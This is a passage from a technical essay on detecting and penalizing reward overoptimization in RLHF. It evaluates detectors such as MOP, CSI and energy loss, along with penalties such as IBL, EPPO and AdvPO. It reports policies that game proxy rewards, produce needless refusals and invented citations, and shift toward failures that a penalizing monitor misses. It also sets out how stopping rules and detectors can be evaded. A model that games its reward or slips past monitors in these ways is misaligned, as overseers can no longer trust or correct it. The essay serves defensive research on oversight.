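The same detector's alarms are therefore much more likely to be correct late in a bad run than at the beginning. For nine out of ten alarms to be correct when 1% of the outputs are overoptimized, the detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is that low takes roughly 3,000 normal outputs with no false alarms.

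A flag that is right 16% of the time can still be useful. Someone who read all 590 flagged outputs would find 95 bad ones, while someone who read 590 random outputs would find about six. Automatically discarding everything flagged is harder to justify, since it would remove about five good outputs for every bad one.

Published figures for other detectors give some idea of what is achievable. When Quan and colleagues used language models as detectors on their benchmark, a Gemini model had a false positive rate of 2.2% and a Qwen model had one of 3.5%. Among 9,900 normal outputs, a rate of 2.2% means 218 false alarms, so even with perfect recall fewer than a third of the flags would be correct. GPT-5 Nano had a false positive rate of 35.3% at a threshold of 0.5, despite an AUC of 0.817. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a good AUC doesn't guarantee that a particular threshold is usable.

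### Correcting MOP for the detector's errors

MOP mixes correct flags with false alarms. If $\pi$ is the share that is overoptimized, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\mathrm{MOP} = \pi R + (1-\pi)F, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{\mathrm{MOP} - F}{R - F}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Suppose MOP is 0.20 and recall is 0.9. If the detector flags 1% of normal trained outputs, the estimated share of overoptimized outputs is 0.19/0.89, or 21%. If it flags 8%, the estimate falls to 0.12/0.82, or 15%.

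The threshold in MOP is meant to give a false positive rate of 1% on SFT outputs. The rate may differ on normal outputs from the trained policy, which are the relevant ones here. If that rate rises from 1% to 8% as the policy improves, MOP can rise by the same amount even if no outputs are overoptimized.

Recall is as important as the false positive rate and harder to know. If the false positive rate is 1% and recall is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same MOP of 0.20 implies that 39% of outputs are overoptimized. By comparison, random variation in a batch of 1,000 outputs shifts MOP by only about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Larger batches won't help much until someone has measured the two error rates.

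### Testing a detector with gold reward

A simulation with a gold reward avoids relying on GPT-4's list of symptoms. Miao and colleagues built one in 2024, but they tested the outliers against GPT-4's labels from other experiments. Their simulation could test both InfoRM's distances and energy loss. Their split of the AlpacaFarm data suits this because it reserves 20,000 instructions for reinforcement learning that neither the gold model nor the proxies have trained on.

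The researchers would generate several SFT answers to each prompt and compare the rewards of the policy's output with the average rewards of those answers. An output counts as overoptimized if its proxy reward is higher than the SFT average and its gold reward is clearly lower. For example, the SFT answers might average 0.5 on proxy reward and 0.4 on gold reward, while the policy's output scores 2.0 and −1.0. An output counts as normal if its gold reward is at least as high as the SFT average. The comparison uses answers to the same prompt because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero.

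Some outputs will fall in between, with a gold reward just below the average. Dropping them makes the detector look better, so researchers should report results with and without them. The gold model can also share errors with the proxy. If both give a high reward to confident advice about water baths, the simulation will label that answer as normal. Building the two models on different base models helps avoid this, and people should also read a sample from each group.

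### Setting the threshold

The threshold should come from normal trained outputs instead of SFT outputs. A developer would collect these outputs at several points in one training run, choose the threshold that flags 1% of them, and keep it fixed for runs with different random seeds. Reporting the false positive rate at each point in those runs would show whether the rate drifts as the policy moves away from the SFT model.

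About 1,500 normal outputs are enough to measure a false positive rate of 1% to within half a percentage point. Measuring a recall of 90% to within five points takes about 140 overoptimized outputs. Both numbers assume the outputs are independent. If one run produces 140 nearly identical refusals, they are closer to one example than to 140, so sampling from several runs is more informative than taking a larger sample from one.

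Without a gold reward, people have to read outputs, including some that the detector didn't flag. *EvilGenie* (2025), which benchmarks cheating on programming problems, manually reviewed every problem that any of its detection methods had flagged, which gave a verified false positive rate for each method. It assumed that the rest were clean without reviewing them, so it could give only a lower bound on the amount of cheating. The review also found honest programs that a hidden test had wrongly flagged as cheating because they were too slow or missed an unusual case.

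Suppose a detector flags 300 of 10,000 outputs and reviewers confirm 240 of them. They also read 500 of the 9,700 unflagged outputs and find 5 bad ones. That suggests about 97 missed cases in total and a recall of 71%. But with only 5 missed cases found, the true recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 88%. When missed cases are rare, reviewers have to read many unflagged outputs to estimate recall precisely.

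### Controls for length and prompts

Overoptimized answers are often longer than normal ones, so a detector might be responding only to length. To check this, researchers can pair each overoptimized output with a normal one of similar length from the same training step and test whether the detector still ranks the overoptimized one higher. Simple scores should also be tested for comparison, including length itself, the KL divergence from the SFT model and the proxy reward. If length alone had an AUC of 0.90 and Mahalanobis distance in the latent space had 0.92, the latent space would add very little.

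Jiang and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in detectors of cheating on programming tests. They had first trained and tested the detectors on labels that left out many failed attempts to cheat. When they added those attempts to the test labels, the AUC of two simple methods for reading the policy's activations fell from 0.995 to 0.977. Those methods had partly learned whether the code passed its tests, which their high AUC on the original labels did not reveal. More flexible detectors, which learned how much weight to give each token, were hardly affected.

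A detector can also use the type of prompt as a shortcut. Miao and colleagues found that overoptimization was more common on prompts from the harmlessness data than on ordinary requests. Suppose that half of the prompts come from each source, and that 40% of the answers to harmlessness prompts and 2% of the answers to ordinary requests are overoptimized. A detector that recognized only the type of prompt would have an AUC of 0.79 on the combined data, but 0.5 within each type, which is no better than guessing. For this reason, Quan and colleagues report the average AUC per source alongside the combined figure.

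The test set should also include kinds of prompts that weren't used to set the threshold. A developer might set the threshold on AlpacaFarm instructions and test the detector on medical questions or requests for fiction. If the false positive rate rises from 1% to 10% on fiction, the detector needs a separate reference set for fiction or shouldn't be used there.

### Kinds of failure the detector hasn't met

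MOP doesn't learn from examples of bad outputs, but Miao and colleagues used such examples when designing it. They justify both the distance measure and the extra mapping by how clearly these choices make overoptimized outputs stand out. A fair test therefore needs failures that didn't influence the design.

Researchers can create test cases of overoptimization by planting a flaw in the reward. One policy might earn a bonus for agreeing with the user, another for citing sources whether or not they exist, and a third for sounding certain. Each run then produces a known kind of failure that the policy has found by optimization. When a supervised classifier is tested on one kind of failure, its training examples should not include that kind.

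Small edits provide a stricter test. Changing "dust" to "water" in a good answer about bathing chinchillas keeps its length, tone and layout but makes the advice harmful. If a detector gives both versions nearly the same score, it can't catch this error at any useful threshold. Edited answers show which differences the representation has kept, but they can't replace outputs that a policy learned to write, because training may change much more than one word. Researchers should report recall separately for each kind of failure, since an average over refusals and factual errors would depend mostly on how many of each they included.

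## Using the signal to penalize, stop or tune training

A developer can subtract a detector's score from the reward, use the score to decide when to end a run, or use it to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty. Subtracting the score affects the policy most, because it changes the reward of every output. It is also most likely to make the detector less reliable, because training then favors bad outputs that the detector misses.

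### Penalizing distance in the latent space

The penalty that Miao and colleagues introduced in October 2025, information bottleneck latent regularization (IBL), subtracts an output's Mahalanobis distance $D$ from the SFT outputs in InfoRM's latent space:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\,D(x,y)$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wording affects IBL only when it changes the latent representation, whereas the KL penalty depends on the probability of every token.

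Suppose the policy has learned to answer in numbered lists, and each of an answer's 200 tokens is twice as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. The logarithm in the KL penalty is then 200 × 0.69 = 139, which lowers the reward by 1.39 points at a coefficient of 0.01. Suppose instead that the policy has learned to give a stock refusal every time, and the SFT model would write that refusal once in 1,000 attempts. The logarithm is then only 6.9, and the penalty is 0.07, a twentieth of the penalty for the numbered list. IBL would penalize the refusal more than the list if the list lay among the ordinary answers in InfoRM's latent space and the refusal lay far outside them.

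IBL also penalizes ordinary outputs. If the SFT outputs are normally distributed in 128 latent dimensions, a typical one has a distance of about 11.3, so it loses 1.13 points at $\gamma = 0.1$. An output at MOP's 1% cutoff loses 1.30 points, and one at a distance of 30 loses 3. An answer at the mean would lose nothing, so the penalty pushes the policy toward the most average answers it can write. Penalizing only the distance beyond the cutoff would remove this pressure. The penalty also grows by only 0.1 points per unit of distance, so moving outward still increases the total reward if the reward model's score rises faster than that. A penalty on the squared distance would grow more steeply.

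To test IBL, Miao and colleagues trained policies on roughly equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers, presenting each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the policy trained with InfoRM and IBL won and lost.

| Base model | Against InfoRM alone: helpfulness | Against InfoRM alone: harmlessness | Against InfoRM with KL: helpfulness | Against InfoRM with KL: harmlessness |
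|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2–24.2 | 39.2–16.3 | 57.0–13.0 | 30.0–24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8–20.8 | 43.6–17.9 | 62.4–16.8 | 32.0–26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5–19.4 | 42.0–20.3 | 50.7–15.9 | 33.3–27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5–28.1 | 34.8–19.6 | 51.2–17.0 | 31.6–27.5 |

*Percentage of wins and losses for InfoRM with IBL; the rest are ties.*

Adding IBL to InfoRM helped mainly on harmlessness prompts, where policies trained with InfoRM alone still got somewhat worse late in training. On helpfulness prompts, those policies did not get worse, and the gains from IBL were small. Distinguishing Llama2-7B's 4-point lead on helpfulness from chance would take about 1,250 independent comparisons, compared with only about 40 for its 22.9-point lead on harmlessness.

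In another experiment, the researchers used two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, which makes overoptimization less common. IBL's lead on harmlessness prompts was then 8.7 points, smaller than any of the four leads in the table. This suggests that the penalty helps by preventing overoptimization, so it does little when overoptimization is rare.

The comparison with the KL penalty shows the opposite pattern: large leads on helpfulness and small ones on harmlessness. This fits the explanation that limits on word probabilities hold back useful changes. The researchers chose the KL coefficient from eight values between 0.0001 and 1, so a badly set penalty is not an obvious alternative explanation.

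Training with a better reward model can still need a penalty. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM alone did worse than a standard reward model with a KL penalty, with 29.7% wins to 37.8% losses on Qwen2.5-7B and 25.1% to 27.3% on Llama3-8B. With the IBL penalty added, InfoRM won more often than it lost, by 33.9% to 27.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and 42.1% to 18.8% on Llama3-8B.

### Penalizing changes in energy loss

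Energy loss-aware PPO (EPPO), from the energy-loss paper by Miao and colleagues, compares the energy loss of the policy's answer with that of the SFT model's answer to the same prompt:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E^{\text{policy}}(x) - \Delta E^{\text{SFT}}(x)\big|$$

The developer calculates the SFT values once, before reinforcement learning starts. Because EPPO uses the absolute difference, it penalizes a fall in energy loss as much as a rise. If the SFT answer has an energy loss of 10, answers with 14 and 6 receive the same penalty. Miao and colleagues treat this as equivalent to penalizing only increases, because average energy loss rose throughout training. But some answers can fall below their SFT value while the average rises, and the paper offers no evidence that a fall signals overoptimization. Penalizing only increases would be a simple variant to test.

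A single SFT answer is also a noisy reference. If energy loss varies between answers to the same prompt with a standard deviation of 1, an unchanged policy will differ from the stored value by 1.13 on average. Averaging over many SFT answers would reduce this to about 0.8, which comes from variation in the policy's own answers.

EPPO restricts only the energy loss of each answer, so the policy can still change its wording, length and layout as long as that loss doesn't change. This freedom is an advantage over the KL penalty only if energy loss tracks overoptimization, because otherwise the policy could overoptimize without changing its energy loss.

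On Llama3-8B, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's answers to those of ordinary PPO by 76% to 7% on helpfulness prompts and 78% to 10% on harmlessness prompts. PPO with a KL penalty was a stronger opponent, and the results varied between models:

| Base model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59–11 | 46–21 | 51–20 | 57–18 |
| Llama2-7B | 49–22 | 56–21 | 41–26 | 55–17 |
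| Mistral-7B | 38–26 | 36–34 | 41–21 | 49–21 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59–12 | 46–23 | 47–17 | 51–15 |

*Percentage of wins and losses for EPPO against PPO with a KL penalty; the rest are ties.*

The two methods were nearly even on Mistral-7B's harmlessness prompts, but EPPO led clearly in most other cases. On Llama3-8B, the researchers also tried five KL coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.5. None of them closed the gap on AlpacaFarm, where EPPO's narrowest lead was the 51% to 20% in the table.

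For dialogue, GPT-4 was told to favor relevant answers that don't stray from a harmless question, which may help EPPO because it targets this kind of straying. Human judgments are therefore a useful check. Two annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which answer, preferred EPPO to PPO with a KL penalty by 49% to 19% on AlpacaFarm and by 51% to 20% on Reddit summaries.

EPPO also beat PPO with a length penalty on Llama3-8B, by 58% to 16% on AlpacaFarm. The penalty made training more stable, but quality still declined late in the run, and penalizing length doesn't stop a policy from writing short, needless refusals.

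EPPO works with both InfoRM and a standard reward model. On harmlessness prompts with Llama3-8B, EPPO combined with InfoRM won 60% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 15%, while IBL won 43.6% and lost 17.9% against InfoRM alone. The two papers used different training settings, so these results don't establish that EPPO is the better penalty, though a direct comparison would be easy to run.

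The best $\eta$ for Llama3-8B was 35 on dialogue and 25 on summarization. Hidden states differ in size between models, so a developer would have to choose $\eta$ again for each new policy.

### Penalizing uncertainty in the reward

Coste and colleagues turned disagreement among reward models into a penalty in two ways. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score in the ensemble as the reward. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

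$$R(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(x,y)$$

In the earlier example of five reward models, answer A had a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.02, while answer B had a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 6.8. Answer A ranks higher only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.15. In their experiments with this method, Miao and colleagues considered values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, of which only 0.5 would put A first. The worst-case rule needs no coefficient and ranks A higher, because A's lowest score is 1.8 and B's is 1.

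Either rule lets the policy write an answer that the SFT model would almost never write, as long as the reward models agree on its score. A KL penalty would discourage that answer even if every reward model scored it correctly.

In the simulations of Coste and colleagues, both rules reduced overoptimization under PPO, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. Later comparisons on real preference data are less favorable. In October 2025, Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with ensembles that used the plain mean, the lowest score or the variance penalty. These are InfoRM's results on helpfulness prompts, so a smaller lead means a better ensemble:

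| Base model | Against the mean | Against the lowest score | Against the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 49.2–15.3 | 44.0–17.7 | 48.7–15.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 37.3–21.3 | 36.1–21.6 | 37.5–20.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3–20.2 | 55.5–16.0 | 49.7–19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8–22.0 | 46.2–17.6 | 44.9–19.6 |

*Percentage of wins and losses for InfoRM; the rest are ties.*

Using the ensemble's lowest score worked somewhat better than using the mean on Llama2-7B, but both cautious rules worked worse than the mean on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The drawback of caution is that the policy also avoids good answers when the ensemble disagrees about them.

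Embedding uncertainty could serve as a similar penalty, with $U(x,y)$ in place of the variance. To avoid the extra pessimism of separate penalties, Zhang and colleagues instead look for the reward weights that are worst for the policy as a whole. Their method is called adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO):

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

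The weights $\phi$ range over a confidence region around the trained ones. The reference answers $y_{\text{ref}}$ can come from the SFT model or from people, and they should be reasonably good, because the method steers the policy toward them. Let $g$ be the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of the reference answers. AdvPO then amounts to subtracting the following from the reward of an answer with embedding $e$:

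$$\frac{b\,e^\top M^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}}$$

For example, let $M$ be diagonal with entries 100 and 1, let $b = 1$, and let the reference answers average (0, 0). A policy writes three answers with the embedding (0, 2) and one with (0, −2), so $g$ is (0, 1). AdvPO subtracts 2 points from each of the first three answers and adds 2 to the fourth, so the average penalty is 1. A separate penalty on each output would subtract 2 points from all four. If all four embeddings were instead (2, 0), which lies in a direction that the preference data covers well, the average penalty would be only 0.2.

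AdvPO therefore discourages answers from all shifting in the same direction into regions the preference data covers poorly, but it tolerates variety among them. The example also shows a risk, because the answer at (0, −2) gains reward even though the preference data gives as little information about it as about the others.

Unlike EPPO, AdvPO keeps a KL penalty, so it removes the limits on word probabilities only if the developer lowers $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO on Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit summaries, where it outperformed both standard PPO and earlier uncertainty penalties in human-assisted evaluations.

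### Stopping a run

Early stopping leaves the reward unchanged and ends training when a monitor indicates overoptimization. Miao and colleagues proposed a rule based on CSI in 2024. At each check, the developer divides the latest change in CSI by the average of all earlier changes:

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{|C_t - C_{t-1}|}{\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}|C_i - C_{i-1}|}$$

Training stops if the latest change is more than 10 times the average of earlier changes. For example, if earlier changes average 25 and the next is 300, the ratio is 12 and training stops. Dividing by the earlier average means the rule doesn't depend on the batch size, as long as the batch size stays the same throughout the run.

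The rule detects jumps but not slow drift. If CSI rises by 25 at every check, the ratio is always 1, even after 100 checks have added 2,500 to the score. The rule is also slow to detect accelerating drift. If each change is 20% larger than the one before, the ratio first exceeds 10 at the 51st check, when the change is about 9,100 times as large as the first.

Frequent checks can also hide a jump. Suppose ten earlier changes average 25, and a rise of 300 is then spread over three checks, with 100 at each. The ratios of these changes to the average of all earlier ones are 4, 3.1 and 2.7, so training continues. Very small early changes make the rule too sensitive. If they average 2, an ordinary change of 25 would end the run.

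The rule's ratio is undefined at the first check because there are no earlier changes to average. The rule takes absolute values, so a sudden fall in CSI also stops training. By the time the monitor shows a jump, the policy has already changed, so the developer should go back to a version saved before the jump. Miao and colleagues give the algorithm but report no run that used it, so the limit of 10 remains an untested suggestion.

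A limit on the level of the signal would catch slow drift. For example, a developer could stop training when MOP exceeds 5% at two checks in a row. If MOP started at 1% and rose by half a percentage point per check, this rule would stop the run after ten rises, while a rule based on jumps would never stop it. The limit should allow for the share of good outputs that the detector flags, which may grow as the policy improves.

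MOP-guided stopping has been tried only on a small scale. In October 2025, Miao and colleagues used it on Llama2-7B with a standard reward model and no penalty. On both AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the policy from the stopped run had a much higher win rate against the SFT model than the policy from the full run. It also did better than a policy trained with a KL penalty.

This is fairly good evidence that MOP can be useful, because MOP was not part of the reward and GPT-4 judged the results by a different standard. However, the paper doesn't give the stopping threshold. If the researchers chose it after seeing the win rates, the result would overstate the benefit of using MOP. The comparison also lacks simpler stopping rules, such as a fixed number of steps or a limit on KL divergence. These might have worked just as well, since almost any early stop helps a run that would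 later collapse.

Stopping also ends learning on every kind of prompt. A policy might be refusing harmless questions while still getting better at summaries. Tracking MOP separately for each type of prompt would let the developer change the mix of prompts or strengthen a penalty instead of ending the run.

### Choosing settings

A detector can also help developers choose settings when no gold reward is available. They train one policy with each setting, for a full or partial run, and compare the detector's results. Miao and colleagues did this with MOP on Llama2-7B to support their choice of 0.1 for the bottleneck coefficient $\beta$. They tested the IBL coefficient $\gamma$ on harmlessness prompts, and MOP was likewise high for values below 0.1 and low from 0.1 upward. They again chose 0.1, the smallest value that kept MOP low, to avoid restricting the policy more than necessary.

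MOP can't be minimized alone, because a policy still identical to the SFT model already has a good score, about 1% with a well-calibrated cutoff. A policy that wrote only the most typical answers could reach 0%. Raising $\gamma$ without limit would push the policy toward one of these outcomes, and MOP wouldn't show that training had stopped producing improvements.

The developer therefore needs a separate measure of quality. Suppose that $\gamma$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 10 give a MOP of 30%, 2% and 1%, and win rates against the SFT model of 52%, 68% and 50%. The policy with the lowest MOP, trained with $\gamma = 10$, has learned almost nothing. The developer can sensibly exclude settings with a high MOP and then choose the one with the best win rate, which here is 0.1. In the actual experiments, win rates judged by GPT-4 also peaked at 0.1 for both coefficients, which supports choosing 0.1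 independently of MOP.

In 2024, Miao and colleagues compared settings with CSI in the same way, and the settings that had produced the best policy also gave the lowest CSI. CSI is harder to compare across reward models, though. Stronger compression can pull all latent representations closer together, which lowers straight-line distances even if the policies write the same answers. Measuring every policy with one fixed InfoRM would avoid this problem.

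### When training works against the detector

Researchers measure a detector's recall on the bad outputs present at the time, but penalizing what it detects changes which bad outputs the policy produces. The penalty lowers the reward for bad outputs that the detector catches and leaves the reward for the others unchanged.

For example, suppose a policy trained without a penalty writes 100 needless refusals and 20 answers with invented citations per 1,000 outputs. The detector catches 90% of the needless refusals but only 10% of the answers with invented citations, so it flags 92 of the 120 bad outputs, a recall of 77%. After training with the detector's score as a penalty, the policy writes 5 needless refusals and 80 answers with invented citations. The detector is unchanged and still catches the same share of each kind, so it now flags about 12 or 13 of the 85 bad outputs, a recall of 15%.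 Correct flags have fallen by 86%, but bad outputs have fallen by only 29%.

Bad outputs of the same kind can also become harder to detect. A refusal that first mentions the chinchilla's diet might lie closer to ordinary answers in the latent space than a generic refusal does. If it receives a smaller penalty, reinforcement learning will favor it, even if the policy doesn't represent the detector or plan around it.

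A penalty's effect also depends on how the developer applies it. In PPO, the penalty is a fixed number attached to a finished answer, so training makes answers with small penalties more probable but doesn't directly adjust hidden states to shrink the penalty. If a developer instead added the energy-loss term to the training loss and differentiated it, the policy could learn to reduce the penalty by rescaling its final hidden state. Normalization would remove most of the rescaling's effect on the policy's words, so energy loss could return to normal while the answers remained bad. Signals from a fixed reward model aren't open to this shortcut because training the policy doesn't change the reward model's weights.

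When training used a monitor's judgments in research from 2025 and 2026, penalties sometimes reduced reward gaming, but in other cases the policy kept gaming the reward in ways the monitor missed. The second outcome occurred in the programming experiment by Jiang and colleagues, although a probe kept out of training still caught nearly all of the cheating. In the biography experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda, the probe that influenced training missed most of the new gaming, perhaps partly because the task was unfamiliar.

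The win rates for IBL and EPPO show that penalizing an imperfect signal can still produce better policies, but they don't measure how well the signal detects the bad outputs that remain. Researchers would need to measure recall on outputs from the penalized policy, with labels from people or a gold reward. Training for several times the usual number of steps would also help, because the published runs made only one pass over the prompts.

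### Keeping a separate signal for monitoring

These problems are a good reason to keep at least one signal out of the reward. MOP can't be that signal if the developer penalizes latent distance, but an activation classifier or human readers could still detect bad outputs that stay close to the SFT outputs. If the developer uses EPPO, InfoRM's latent space can serve as the separate signal.

The separate signal should also make different mistakes from the one used in training. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of bad outputs, and training removes everything the first one catches. The second still catches 80% of what remains if their mistakes are unrelated, but none of it if both miss the same outputs. Two detectors that read the same latent representation, or that learned from the same labeled examples, are likely to miss many of the same outputs.

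Stopping and tuning also select policies by the detector's score, but much less intensely than a penalty does, because a penalty influences every update in a run and choosing among eight settings is only one decision. The selection can still add up if a team reuses the same detector for hundreds of decisions. In that case, the team would do well to reserve another check for the final policy, such as having people read a random sample of outputs.

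If a developer reserves a signal for monitoring, training can't use it to improve the policy. A developer with only one good detector may prevent more bad outputs by using it as a penalty than by monitoring with it. I think using it as a penalty is reasonable when people can read enough outputs to notice new failures, but much riskier when the detector is the only check.

The table compares the signals as tools for training.

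| Signal | Added cost | Suitable use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance (IBL and MOP) | Very little if InfoRM supplies the reward; otherwise another model has to read every monitored output | Penalty, or stopping and tuning if the reward doesn't include it | Bad outputs can lie close to SFT outputs |
| CSI | Answers to test prompts and clustering at each check | Alarm for sudden changes in a run | The published stopping rule misses slow drift |
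| Energy loss (EPPO) | A stored SFT value for each prompt and two norms per token | Penalty, with a different signal for monitoring | Many kinds of bad output may leave this one number unchanged |
| Ensemble variance or lowest score | Several reward models, or several adapters | Penalty, possibly with a small KL penalty | All the reward models can share an error |
| Embedding uncertainty (AdvPO) | A stored matrix and reference answers | Penalty on a shared drift into unfamiliar territory | The embedding may not record the flaw |
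| Activation classifier | Labeled examples and a small calculation per token | Separate monitor | It may miss new kinds of gaming, or weaken as the policy changes |
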